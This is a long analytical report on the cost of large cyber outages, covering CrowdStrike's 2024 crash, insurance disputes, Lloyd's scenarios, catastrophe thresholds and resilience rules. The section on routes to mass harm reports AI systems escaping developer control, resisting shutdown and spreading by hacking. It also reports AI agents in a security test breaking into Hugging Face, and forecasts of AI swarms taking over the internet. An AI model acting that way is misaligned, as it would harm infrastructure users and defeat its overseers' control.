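Thomas Hazlett, a former chief economist of the US Federal Communications Commission, expected "huge economic costs" from even a few days offline. beSpacific quotes him comparing this to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which by his figure cost over $120 billion. The comparison is loose because those attacks also destroyed buildings and killed almost 3,000 people.

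Borg's result is the better guide to an accidental outage of a day or two, and the Spanish data quantify it. No comparable measurement exists for a failure that hit a whole advanced economy for more than four days. Iran's outage lasted long enough, but the war makes the country's economic figures hard to use.

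## How large the losses could be, and whether they amount to a global catastrophe

A week without the internet could cost a large country a few hundred billion dollars. The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 cost far less. Most estimates of its cost come from companies that sell insurance or advise insurers. These companies have useful data, but they also profit when clients worry about outages.

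### What 19 July 2024 cost

Parametrix, a New York company that monitors cloud services and sells insurance against their failure, published the best-known estimate of the losses five days after the outage. *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) puts the losses of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. The estimate counts only direct losses (lost revenue and extra expenses), according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. About a quarter of the companies had such losses, averaging $44 million each.

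| Sector | Direct loss | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | $1,938 million | 36% |
| Banking | $1,149 million | 21% |
| Airlines | About $860 million | 16% |
| Manufacturing | $36 million | 1% |
| All other sectors | About $1,420 million | 26% |

The six airlines on the list lost the most per company, $143 million on average, though that is less than two days of their revenue. The 130 manufacturers together earn about 18 times as much as the airlines but lost very little, because the outage hit only about six of them.

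Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) uses the company's tracking of the service status of 6,000 technology businesses. Parametrix fed this data into its own financial model, whose formulas it does not give. Figures that the airlines released later offer some support for the result. Delta put its net loss at about $500 million and United its covered loss at $114 million, which leaves about $250 million of the estimate for the other four airlines. That is plausible, since American recovered within about a day.

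The $5.4 billion leaves out smaller companies, other countries and the knock-on costs to customers of the affected firms. The worldwide total was therefore higher, possibly several times higher, but nobody has measured it.

Insurers paid only a small part of the losses. Parametrix put the insured share at 10% to 20%, or $540 million to $1.08 billion, by applying a ratio from past studies rather than counting claims. Guy Carpenter, which arranges reinsurance (insurance for insurers), estimated $300 million to $1 billion worldwide in *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024). CyberCube, which sells risk models to insurers, used its own model to estimate $400 million to $1.5 billion, about 3% to 10% of the world's yearly spending on cyber insurance.

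Several features of cyber policies kept the insured share low. Guy Carpenter says that cover for business interruption usually starts after a waiting period of 4 to 12 hours. With an eight-hour waiting period, a company that lost $100,000 an hour for ten hours could claim only $200,000 of its $1 million loss. Large companies also agree to bear the first part of any loss themselves. Fortune (2024) reports that some policies offer less cover for an accident than for an attack.

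CyberCube called the outage a "foreshock" of what a cyber catastrophe could do. A year later, Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on* reported that people in the industry said the effect on insurers' finances had been negligible but called the outage a "close call".

### United against its insurer

United's claim is an example of how companies and insurers divide such a loss. The airline had to bear the first $50 million itself. Above that, it had up to $200 million of cyber insurance, in layers from several insurers. Homesite Insurance had agreed to pay up to $5 million, half of a $10 million layer that starts when the insured part of the loss passes $45 million.

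On 20 July 2026, Homesite asked a federal court in Chicago to rule that it owed nothing on United's CrowdStrike claim. United sued Homesite for breach of contract and bad faith the next day. United says seven other insurers reviewed the same loss and paid (Insurance Business, *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim*, 2026).

United says it lost $113.7 million, including $20.4 million spent on meals, hotels, travel credits and other payments to stranded passengers. It argues that its policy covers those payments because federal rules required them. Homesite, using United's own phrase, calls some of them gestures of goodwill and says United has not identified a law that required them (Romero 2026, *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered*).

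Whether Homesite owes anything depends on the $20.4 million in passenger payments. The full claim leaves $63.7 million for insurers after United's own $50 million, enough to exhaust Homesite's layer. Without the passenger payments, only $43.2 million is left, less than the $45 million at which that layer begins.

Homesite also alleges that United counted money it recovered from third parties towards its own $50 million instead of subtracting it from the claim. Homesite disputes lost revenue on later flights that ran on schedule. The court has yet to judge either company's allegations.

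If United wins, its insurers will pay 56% of the loss, far above the 10% to 20% that Parametrix assumed for large companies, but United will still bear the other 44%. CrowdStrike is not a party to the case. If the contractual limit on liability that it claims against Delta holds, CrowdStrike may pay less for its mistake than its customers or their insurers.

### The Lloyd's scenario

The most widely quoted estimate of losses from a much worse event is $3.5 trillion, from a scenario that Lloyd's, the London insurance market, modelled with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies (Lloyd's, 2023). In the scenario, attackers hit a major payments system and disrupt businesses around the world. The estimate covers lost output in 107 countries over five years, with recovery times that depend on each economy's structure, exposure and resilience. The United States loses $1.1 trillion, China $470 billion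 and Japan $200 billion.

The $3.5 trillion is the probability-weighted average of the losses in three versions of the attack. Lloyd's published the smallest and largest losses, and the middle one can be calculated from the average.

| Version | Loss over five years | Share of world output over those years | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | $2.2 trillion | 0.3% | 3.32% |
| Severe | About $9 trillion (implied) | 1.4% | 0.50% |
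| Extreme | $16 trillion | 2.5% | 0.12% |

The probabilities add up to 3.94%. Multiplying that by $3.5 trillion gives about $140 billion, which Lloyd's calls the expected loss.

Those probabilities are the weakest part of the scenario. Lloyd's gives the major version a 3.32% chance over the next five years but also describes it as a 1-in-30-year event, which implies about 16% over five years. If the 1-in-30 figure is right, the expected loss over five years is closer to $700 billion. If 3.32% is right, the major version is roughly a 1-in-150-year event. Either way, the probabilities are judgements, because no attack has disabled a major payments system for long enough to do this kind of damage.

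The size of the loss also depends on how well fallbacks work. In the real attack that Kotidis and Schreft studied, fallbacks cut stopped payments by more than half. Lloyd's also has a commercial interest, since its market writes over a fifth of the world's cyber insurance.

Other scenarios give very different totals. In *Global ransomware attack could cost businesses almost $200bn, new study finds*, Lloyd's put the cost of an earlier scenario from the same Cambridge centre, about ransomware that spreads by itself, at about a seventeenth of the payments figure. In Chang and colleagues' simulations of malware at a cloud provider, losses for the 100 largest American banks were at least $43.5 billion in the worst cases. For individual companies, the International Monetary Fund estimated in April 2024 that extreme losses had more than quadrupled since 2017, to $2.5 billion. UnitedHealth's costs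 from the Change Healthcare attack passed that figure the same year, though they may include items that the IMF did not count.

### Why past losses say little about the worst case

Disaster losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that most are small but a few are thousands of times larger and can make up much of the total. A few dozen past losses therefore give a poor idea of how large losses can get. A sample that size works well for height, because no adult is ten times as tall as another.

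Suppose a researcher has records of 50 cyber incidents that each cost at least $10 million. The losses fit a simple pattern in which one incident in ten costs at least $100 million and one in a hundred at least $1 billion. The researcher wants to know about much larger losses.

On a heavy-tailed curve, incidents that cost ten times as much remain ten times rarer. On a lighter-tailed curve, this holds only up to $1 billion. Above that, incidents that cost ten times as much are a hundred times rarer, because backups, manual work and emergency lending start to contain the damage.

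| How rare the incident is | Cost on the heavy curve | Cost on the lighter curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 in 100 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | $10 trillion | $100 billion |

The two curves are identical for small losses but differ a hundredfold for the rarest. The 50 records provide little evidence for choosing between them, because the chance that none of the 50 reaches $10 billion is 95% on the heavy curve and 99.5% on the lighter one. Even if the heavy curve is right, it would take about 1,000 incidents to expect a single loss that large.

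Past averages are misleading for the same reason. On the heavy curve, counting losses up to $10 trillion, incidents above $1 billion account for two-thirds of the average loss. But there is a 61% chance that none of the 50 records is that large, in which case their average will be much too low.

The historical record includes one very large loss, NotPetya, which cost roughly $10 billion by an official estimate. A set of 50 incidents is about ten times as likely to include a loss of that size on the heavy curve as on the lighter one. If NotPetya cost $3 billion instead, the ratio falls to about three, so a worst-case forecast can depend heavily on one uncertain loss estimate.

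### Measuring the losses against the thresholds

The usual threshold for a global catastrophe is 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of losses in 2008 dollars (about $15 trillion today).

| Event | Loss | Recorded or modelled | Share of $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike outage, largest American companies only | $5.4 billion | Recorded event, estimated loss | 0.05% |
| NotPetya | About $10 billion | Recorded event, estimated loss | 0.1% |
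| Seven days without the internet in the United States | $207 billion | Modelled, highest of four cases | 2% |
| Lloyd's payments attack, average | $3.5 trillion | Modelled | 35% |
| Lloyd's payments attack, extreme version | $16 trillion | Modelled | 160% |

Only Lloyd's extreme scenario exceeds the threshold, and it does so even in today's prices. It would cut world output by 2.5% over five years, a bad global recession that would count as a catastrophe even if nobody died. For comparison, Lloyd's (2024) put the average loss from a future pandemic at $13.6 trillion, almost four times the cyber figure, and the worst case at $41.7 trillion.

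A worldwide internet failure would have to last for months to do as much damage. The world produces roughly $120 trillion a year, or $330 billion a day. If 60% of this depends on the internet and people later make up a fifth of what they miss, as in the last days of the worst American case, the loss is about $158 billion a day. It would reach $10 trillion after 63 days and $15 trillion after 95. Iran's shutdown lasted 88 days, but it covered only one country.

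No recorded software failure or cyber attack has killed anywhere near 10 million people. Delayed treatment probably kills some people in any long hospital outage, but the death toll from a failure lasting days would almost certainly be thousands of times smaller than 10 million unless the failure led to some further disaster.

### What would have to follow for millions to die

A long loss of electricity is the most direct route to a global catastrophe. Attackers would have to destroy equipment, because operators can turn undamaged equipment back on. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and staff restored it within about six hours, largely by going to substations and closing the switches by hand. Large transformers can take more than a year to replace, so an attack that wrecked many of them could cause a blackout lasting months.

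Even a long, widespread blackout might not kill 10 million people. The nearly 3,000 extra deaths that followed Hurricane Maria's long blackout were about 0.09% of Puerto Rico's population. At the same rate, a blackout across the United States would kill about 300,000 people, and one across the whole world about 7.5 million. The rate in a worldwide blackout would probably be higher, because Puerto Rico received food, fuel and generators from outside, and nobody would be able to send them. A blackout in the United States alone would need a death rate about 30 times Maria's to kill 10 million people.

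Food or medicine supplies could also fail without a blackout, but only if the disruption lasted for weeks in many countries. Suppliers can repeat last week's deliveries only while warehouses have fuel and drivers who trust that they will be paid. Countries that import most of their grain are probably more exposed, because they also need working ports and foreign sellers willing to ship on credit.

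An outage could kill far more people, far faster, if it led to war. A government that loses its power grid or military communications during a crisis may not know whether an accident, a criminal or an enemy is responsible, and could retaliate before it finds out. In 2025 Cloudflare's engineers mistook the effects of their own faulty file for an attack, even without the pressure of a military crisis. If the conflict became nuclear, 10 million people could die in a day, although most people would class that as a nuclear war rather than a cyber catastrophe.

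The remaining route is losing control of AI systems. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of new technologies, describes how this might happen. An AI system that was bending rules to reach its goal could start running on computers outside its developer's control. Nobody could then switch it off, and it could spread by breaking into more machines or finding money to rent them. He thought such a system might have no motive to hack a hospital, but human enemies could easily use AI against critical infrastructure.

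John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the same outlet that this was unrealistic for now. The most capable models need huge data centres, so there would be few places a runaway copy could run. He would worry more if there were theoretical evidence that a model could copy itself onto other systems. This limit will weaken if smaller models become as capable as today's largest.

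### The forecasts of 2026

In 2026, leaders of AI companies began to predict large cyber disasters. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in a June essay that the most advanced models could disrupt financial systems and critical infrastructure, according to The Free Press Journal. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected it to grow if AI became more powerful without safeguards.

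Amodei based this on an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He acknowledged that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he worried that a more capable swarm with equally bad goals could have caused a catastrophe.

Security experts disagreed about how far this incident supports the forecast. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) points out that the agents were taking a hacking test with their safety filters switched off. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, blamed negligence. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that the internet runs on too many different networks and technologies for a single takeover to be practical.

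Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, emphasised that an ordinary botnet runs on stolen machines almost for free, while an AI swarm needs computing power for as long as it operates. Companies that sell access to models can cut attackers off, and attackers who use open models have to pay for the computing themselves.

Cost limits some attacks much more than others. At the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's Zero Energy runs, attacking a million companies one by one would cost $168 million. Attacking a vendor that serves a million companies might cost a tiny fraction of that. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that a swarm would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect, and that swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage. So the strongest argument against Amodei's version, that nobody can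 take over the whole internet, does little to rule out an attack through shared software.

AI companies are also planning for the aftermath of a disaster. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies expect a large event, most likely a cyber attack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told her they expected a major event within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI said it does not treat its scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

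The exercises are evidence of what executives believe, but weak evidence that a disaster is coming. The insiders are unnamed, and their planning focuses mainly on Congress and public anger. Curi's example of recent harm is a hacker who allegedly used AI tools to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. Such a theft is serious, but very different from shutting a bank down.

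Amodei's estimate of hundreds of billions of dollars is also well short of a global catastrophe, since even $900 billion is only 9% of the $10 trillion threshold. Losses would pass the threshold only if they grew further, as he fears, or if one of the extra steps above occurred.

### Thirty years of cyber doom

Sean Lawson, who studies how officials and companies talk about cyber threats, argues in *The Day After 2* (2026) that such warnings have followed the same script in American cyber policy for thirty years. Experts treat a catastrophe as inevitable, assume that the public will panic, and predict that Washington will act only afterwards, unless fear of the scenario moves it first. News organisations then report the experts' worry as if it were evidence of the threat.

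The phrase "the day after" comes from a 1983 television film about nuclear war. The research organisation RAND turned it into a planning method in the 1990s. One of its exercises, published in 1996, imagined a Middle East crisis in which Iran launched devastating cyber attacks on its neighbours and the United States. The United States has been at war with Iran since February 2026, and Lawson observes that cyber attacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses.

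Lawson objects to scenarios that work as marketing, not to planning. He argues that these scenarios use fear to win policies that suit the people who tell them, and that they often backfire. He thinks AI companies aim theirs at Congress. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) raises a related concern about Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, who proposed that the industry slow down when his company was leading the AI race and preparing to go public. Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Amodei did ask for government involvement, and argued that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage.

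Lawson's history is a strong reason to distrust any particular predicted date or scenario, and it also matters that a government at war did so little damage by cyber attack. But a motive to exaggerate does not make a forecast false, and thirty years without a disaster are weaker evidence about rare events than they seem. A disaster with a 1-in-30 chance of happening each year would still have a 36% chance of not happening in thirty years. At 1 in 100, the chance would be 74%. The record is good evidence against a yearly risk above about 10%, but weak evidence against anything much lower.

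Past attacks also reflect restraint that a war could end, as the case of the Chinese state group Volt Typhoon suggests. Iran's weak performance may be a poor guide to what China or Russia could do. AI also gives serious hacking ability to people who don't fear retaliation as governments do, and threats of retaliation would not deter a swarm of AI agents that nobody was directing.

The 2026 forecasts are unusual because they have deadlines. The insiders who spoke to Curi expected a major event by about October 2027, so their prediction can fail in the way Lawson describes. Amodei's is harder to test because he predicted what a swarm could be capable of by September 2027. A year without a major event could mean either that he was wrong or that companies had kept their systems under control.

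## What limits the damage

Vendors can limit how many machines a bad update reaches, and customers can prepare to keep working when a product fails. CrowdStrike and Microsoft have changed how they release and repair software since 2024, and European regulators have begun to supervise some of the suppliers that financial firms share.

### Sending an update to a few machines first

The file CrowdStrike released on 19 July 2024 crashed about 8.5 million computers. If the company had first sent it to 1% of its customers' machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. Staff who noticed within the hour could have withdrawn the file and prevented the other 99% of the crashes. With a first group of 0.1%, about 8,500 machines would have crashed.

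A very small group misses rarer faults, though. The July file was easy to catch because it crashed every machine that read it, but many faults appear only on an unusual combination of hardware and software. If a fault crashes one machine in 10,000, a group of 100 has a 1% chance of including an affected machine. A group of 85,000 would include eight or nine, but those few crashes would still have to be distinguishable from the ordinary ones in any large fleet.

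A computer stuck in a restart loop sends no error report, so the vendor's main sign of trouble is a drop in the number of sensors connecting. This works only for machines that would normally be on. At 04:09 UTC most European office laptops were off, so waiting an hour would have revealed little about them. A good first group to receive an update therefore includes servers and covers several time zones.

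Releasing updates in stages means that most customers get new protection later. Suppose a vendor sends each file to 1% of machines at once, another 9% after an hour and the remaining 90% after four hours. The average wait is then about 3.7 hours.

| Staff notice the fault after | Machines that have received the file | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1% | 85,000 |
| 2 hours | 10% | 850,000 |
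| 5 hours | All | 8.5 million |

The delay matters more as attacks speed up, because an intruder could be deep inside a network before the new pattern arrived.

A vendor could set the delay by comparing the crashes it avoids with the break-ins it allows. CrowdStrike sends ten to twelve files a day, or about 4,000 a year. If one file in 40,000 is as bad as the July one, a bad file goes out about once every ten years. Waiting an hour would avoid 8.4 million crashes from that file, which averages 210 crashes per file sent. If a hacked machine costs ten times as much as a crashed one, waiting is worthwhile when the file would have saved fewer than 21 machines from being hacked during that hour.

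Many routine files would probably pass that test. A file that blocks an attack already spreading through thousands of machines would fail it, and the vendor should send it sooner. But urgent files are more likely to have defects because staff write them in a hurry. Even a ten-minute wait would catch a fault that crashes machines immediately. The calculation also treats every crash as equally harmful, but crashes that happen together probably do more damage, which is a reason to wait longer.

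### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft have changed

| Change | Stage reached by early December 2026 | Effect on a repeat of July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release of Falcon's pattern files | In use | Only the early groups crash, if staff notice in time |
| Customer control over pattern files | In use, if the customer chooses it | Spares the machines that a customer holds back |
| Falcon's self-recovery | In use | Could end the restart loop without a technician |
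| Microsoft's quick machine recovery | Available on Windows 11 | Could send a repair to machines that will not start |
| Microsoft's Cloud Rebuild | In a preview update | Could reinstall Windows where other repairs fail |
| Security software outside the kernel | Platform released, Falcon's version due in early 2027 | Falcon might fail while Windows keeps running |

CrowdStrike now sends each new pattern file to a small test group first and then to a series of larger ones. After each stage it waits, checks data from the machines and withdraws the file if it finds a problem, according to its root cause analysis. Neither that document nor CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) gives the size of the groups or the length of the waits, so outsiders cannot calculate how many machines a similar fault would crash today.

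Customers can set separate schedules for test systems, workstations and critical servers, or lock a machine to a particular version of the pattern files. An airline could install new files on office laptops immediately and on its crew-scheduling servers a day later. Delaying protects a customer only because others install the files first. If every customer delayed its servers by the same 24 hours, a fault that affected only servers would still hit all of them at the same time.

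CrowdStrike says its sensor can now detect when a computer is crashing repeatedly and automatically switch it into safe mode. That would address the slowest part of the 2024 repair, but it has not been tested in a failure on that scale.

Microsoft released quick machine recovery for Windows 11 in 2025, after CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* reported plans for its general release with controls for companies' IT staff. When a computer repeatedly fails to start, the feature loads a small separate system, connects to the internet and looks for a repair from Microsoft. In July 2024 it could have deleted the faulty CrowdStrike file on many machines that technicians had to visit.

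Cloud Rebuild reinstalls Windows from Microsoft's servers without a USB drive, even on a PC that will not start (Huculak, 2026, *Microsoft’s Cloud Rebuild for Windows 11*). It arrived in a preview update around the start of November (Harper, 2026, *Windows 11 Adds Cloud Rebuild To Rescue Bricked Computers*). If 500 office computers each download 6 gigabytes over a shared line of one gigabit per second, the downloads take 6 hours and 40 minutes. Microsoft offers a cache that can keep one copy inside the company's network.

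Cloud Rebuild could help after a wiper such as NotPetya if the malware had spared the recovery system, but it would not restore the company's files. Like quick machine recovery, it needs a working internet connection and working Microsoft servers, so neither would help during an internet failure.

### Moving security software out of the kernel

In June 2025 Microsoft promised selected vendors an early version of a platform for running security products outside the kernel (*The Windows Resiliency Initiative*, 2025). But Geller (2026) reported in March 2026 that customers might wait years for results. About a dozen of the roughly 100 companies in Microsoft's security programme were working closely on the platform, and they had to search decades of their own code to list the functions they needed.

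The platform became generally available on Windows 11 sooner than that, on 17 November 2026, according to Microsoft's *What's next*. Security products can use it to monitor files, running programs and system settings from outside the kernel, and to block suspicious activity. Eight vendors, including Microsoft, have announced products that will use it. Sophos and Bitdefender planned theirs for the end of 2026 and CrowdStrike for the first quarter of 2027, when Microsoft's own Defender will still be in preview.

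Experts warned Geller that security products outside the kernel are slower and less protected against tampering. Pavel Yosifovich, a specialist in how Windows works, added that such products have detected a new program only after it starts, so fast malware could finish before being stopped. The platform's blocking function seems designed to address that problem. Its speed and resistance to tampering will be clearer once customers use the products.

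CrowdStrike's Alex Ionescu described Microsoft's platform as a way to "augment the kernel-level protection" in Falcon, which suggests that Falcon will keep a kernel driver. Tony Anscombe of ESET, another vendor in the project, also expects security products to run partly in the kernel and partly outside it. Ionescu's statement leaves open whether Falcon will stop reading pattern files in the kernel, the change that would have kept computers running in July 2024. The first release is for Windows 11, a desktop system, so it does not cover servers, whose crashes can stop work for a whole organisation. Because all eight vendors will use Microsoft's code, a bug in the platform could affect all their products at once.

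### Paying for a second supplier

The debate over software monoculture is mostly about whole economies, but an organisation can also vary its own systems. An airline could run one copy of its crew-scheduling system on servers protected by CrowdStrike's Falcon and another on servers protected by a different vendor's product. CrowdStrike's faulty July file would then have crashed only one copy, whereas Delta lost its backups too. The airline would have to pay for extra licences, and its staff would have to learn and maintain both products. The second copy would also give thieves another possible way in.

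Running a second operating system protects against faults that affect only one, such as the faulty July 2024 Falcon update, which did not affect Mac or Linux. But an organisation that runs Falcon on Windows, Mac and Linux still depends on CrowdStrike's releases for all three.

Cloud customers can spread their work across regions, which are groups of data centres in different places. A company that keeps a full spare in a second region pays for 200% of the capacity it needs. With three regions that can each carry half the load, it pays for 150% and can keep running if any one fails. Copying data between regions and practising the switch add to the cost. Using several regions would have kept many services running in October 2025, when Amazon's outage was centred on northern Virginia, though some of Amazon's services in other regions also failed.

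A second cloud region does not protect against an error that affects both regions. In May 2024 a configuration error at Google Cloud deleted the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, in two regions at once, because both regions were under the same subscription. More than half a million members could not use their online accounts for about a week. UniSuper recovered with the help of backups outside the deleted system, including copies at another provider.

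Redundancy protects less when the backups share a hidden supplier. Suppose two vendors are each down on one day in 1,000, independently. Both are down on the same day once in a million days. If both also rely on a login service that fails on one day in 10,000, the chance rises to about 101 in a million. Halving each vendor's own failure rate would cut that only to about 100 in a million, because nearly all the risk comes from the login service. Contracts may not mention such a service, so the surest way to find it is to switch off one supplier and see what stops.

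### Practising the fallback

A manual fallback works only if staff can still do the job by hand. In March 2019 ransomware hit Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees. Many plants switched to paper orders and manual controls, with help from older workers who remembered the methods. The division that makes shaped aluminium parts reached about half its normal output within days and 70% to 80% after a week, although one of its units was almost at a standstill. Norsk Hydro restored its systems from backups and paid no ransom, but it still lost tens of millions of dollars.

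Practice can increase the share of normal work that staff can do with a fallback such as paper. If a clinic manages 50% of its normal work on paper and training raises this to 70%, the lost work falls by two-fifths, from 50% to 30%, with no change to the computers. Training takes staff time every year, and working on paper still leads to more errors. Few organisations could justify keeping enough trained people to do all their work by hand.

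Offline backups protect against attackers who destroy data or lock the backup systems, and a company that keeps them does not have to rely on luck to recover its directory, as Maersk did. But an intruder may have been inside for weeks, as at SolarWinds, so an organisation has to keep several older copies in case the latest one contains the attacker's changes. Work done since the last copy is lost. Offline copies would have done little for the computers that crashed in July 2024, because their data was mostly intact.

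Backups can also fail without anyone noticing. On 31 January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a service for storing program code, deleted the main database by mistake. Staff then found that none of the company's five methods of backup and copying was working properly. They restored the database from a copy that an engineer had happened to make six hours earlier. Rehearsing a restoration would have exposed the problem and shown how long the work takes. For example, restoring 100 terabytes at one gigabyte a second takes almost 28 hours, even from good backups.

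Joint exercises with the government helped American banks find a similar gap, and in 2015 the industry set up a scheme called Sheltered Harbor. Member banks copy their customers' account records every night, in a standard format, to a vault isolated from their networks. If a bank's systems were destroyed, another firm could use the records to give customers access to their money. The scheme protects against corrupted balances better than an ordinary backup site does, but it has not been used in a real emergency.

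### The European Union's rules for finance

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms in the European Union since January 2025. It requires them to manage technology risks, test their resilience and report major incidents. Their contracts with suppliers must cover continuity, audits and how the firm can leave, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*.

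DORA also lets the EU's three financial supervisors, including the securities markets authority ESMA, oversee critical third parties directly. They used financial firms' registers of contracts to judge how many firms depended on each supplier, for what, and how easily they could replace it (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025).

ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) contains 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the data centre company Equinix, and Bloomberg. CrowdStrike, Cloudflare and ION are not on it, and neither are specialist AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026), an official said at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the framework,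 but there is no timetable.

The supervisors can demand information, inspect a listed supplier and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to cooperate faces daily fines of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months, which is at most about 0.5% of a year's turnover. A supplier that cooperates but ignores a recommendation does not face these fines, but national regulators can order financial firms to suspend or stop using it. Such an order would be most disruptive for the suppliers that pose the greatest danger, because the supervisors list suppliers partly for being hard to replace.

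The list also names some suppliers' European subsidiaries. In *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report doubts about how much control this gives regulators over American cloud providers. Amazon's 2025 outage, for example, began in Virginia. TLT also warns that suppliers may refuse customers' audits on the grounds that regulators are already checking them.

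So far DORA has mainly produced information about incidents, and no supervisor appears to have announced a fine against a listed supplier. Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025. About a third crossed borders and only 10% involved cybersecurity, according to ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026). Almost a third were linked to suppliers or other outside organisations, according to a summary by the Spanish markets regulator, CNMV, *Report on major ICT-related incidents in the EU financial sector 2025* (2026). The regulator cautions that countries and sectors report differently. The direct effect on customers was generally limited.

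DORA would not have prevented the 2024 outage even if it had applied then. Its supervisors check whether listed suppliers manage their risks well, but they do not approve individual updates, and CrowdStrike is not listed. DORA's duty to test and plan might have helped some banks recover faster, but the law does not cover airlines or hospitals.

### Britain's critical third parties

Britain's regime for critical third parties covers far fewer companies. The Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury designated Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, effective 13 July 2026, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. The Treasury expects to add only a few others, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes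 first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026).

The four suppliers must identify and manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. The Bank of England and two other regulators can set rules for them, investigate them and enforce the rules. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains that this oversight covers only the services that matter to finance, and that banks remain responsible for their choice of supplier.

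Regulators have had little time to enforce the regime. From 18 March 2027, new rules will also require financial firms to report operational incidents and their dependence on suppliers, which should help regulators notice a company like CrowdStrike. Regulating the companies on the current list would not have prevented CrowdStrike's faulty July 2024 update, but the regime could have required one of the four listed companies to show how it tests similar updates.

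### The Cyber Resilience Act and the American position

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to makers of software and devices that connect to a network, whoever buys them. It came into force in December 2024, but only the reporting duties have started. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively using, and severe security incidents, through ENISA's Single Reporting Platform. They must send a first warning within 24 hours.

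The main rules of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) start on 11 December 2027. Makers will have to design products securely and fix flaws throughout each product's support period, and some products will need an outside assessment, according to Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel*. A product sold before that date is generally exempt unless its maker substantially changes it, but the reporting duty still applies, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

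The Act is mainly about flaws that attackers can use, so it would probably not have stopped an accidental crash. Its rule that makers must let users postpone automatic security updates would have helped cautious customers, because Falcon's customers could not postpone pattern files in 2024. But the Act also requires makers to fix flaws without delay, and it does not specifically require a staged rollout.

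The United States has no equivalent list of critical suppliers. A 1962 law lets federal regulators examine companies that provide services to banks, and since 2022 banks have had to report serious computer incidents within 36 hours. No agency can examine a security vendor on the grounds that airlines or hospitals depend on it. The official response to the 2024 outage included a congressional hearing and the investigation of Delta. Existing American rules would not have prevented the outage, because none covered how CrowdStrike tested or released its files.

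### Whether vendors should pay for the damage

Vendors usually limit their liability by contract, so customers bear most of the loss. CrowdStrike claims that its liability to Delta is capped at around 1% of what the airline is seeking. A vendor may therefore skip a precaution that would save others more than it costs.

Suppose a staged rollout costs a vendor $5 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of an outage that would cost customers $5.4 billion from 2% to 0.2%. The rollout saves customers an average of $97 million a year. If the outage would cost the vendor only $200 million in refunds, legal fees and lost sales, the rollout saves the vendor an average of $3.6 million a year, which is less than it costs. If the vendor were fully liable for customers' losses, it would have a financial reason to pay for the rollout.

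Reputation provides some of the same pressure, but it seems weak, since CrowdStrike kept nearly all its customers. The company also used its post-outage discounts and credits to introduce customers to a flexible licence that makes it easier to adopt more of its products, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Some of the compensation may therefore have made customers more dependent on the company.

The first objection to liability is that it could slow updates that people need. A vendor liable for crashes, but not for attacks it failed to stop, would hold files back too long. In the earlier example, an hour's wait is worthwhile if it exposes fewer than 21 machines to hacking, but this vendor would wait even if doing so exposed 2,000.

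Liability could also leave fewer vendors. The largest American companies' estimated losses from the outage alone exceeded CrowdStrike's revenue of about $4 billion in the year to January 2025. Full compensation might have bankrupted CrowdStrike while thousands of customers still relied on it for protection. A new competitor, unlike Microsoft, could not survive such a bill and might struggle to buy insurance. The volunteers who maintain free software such as PHP would have even more reason to stop.

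Customers also influence their own losses. If a vendor paid for every loss, airlines would have less reason to fix weaknesses such as those in Delta's crew-tracking system.

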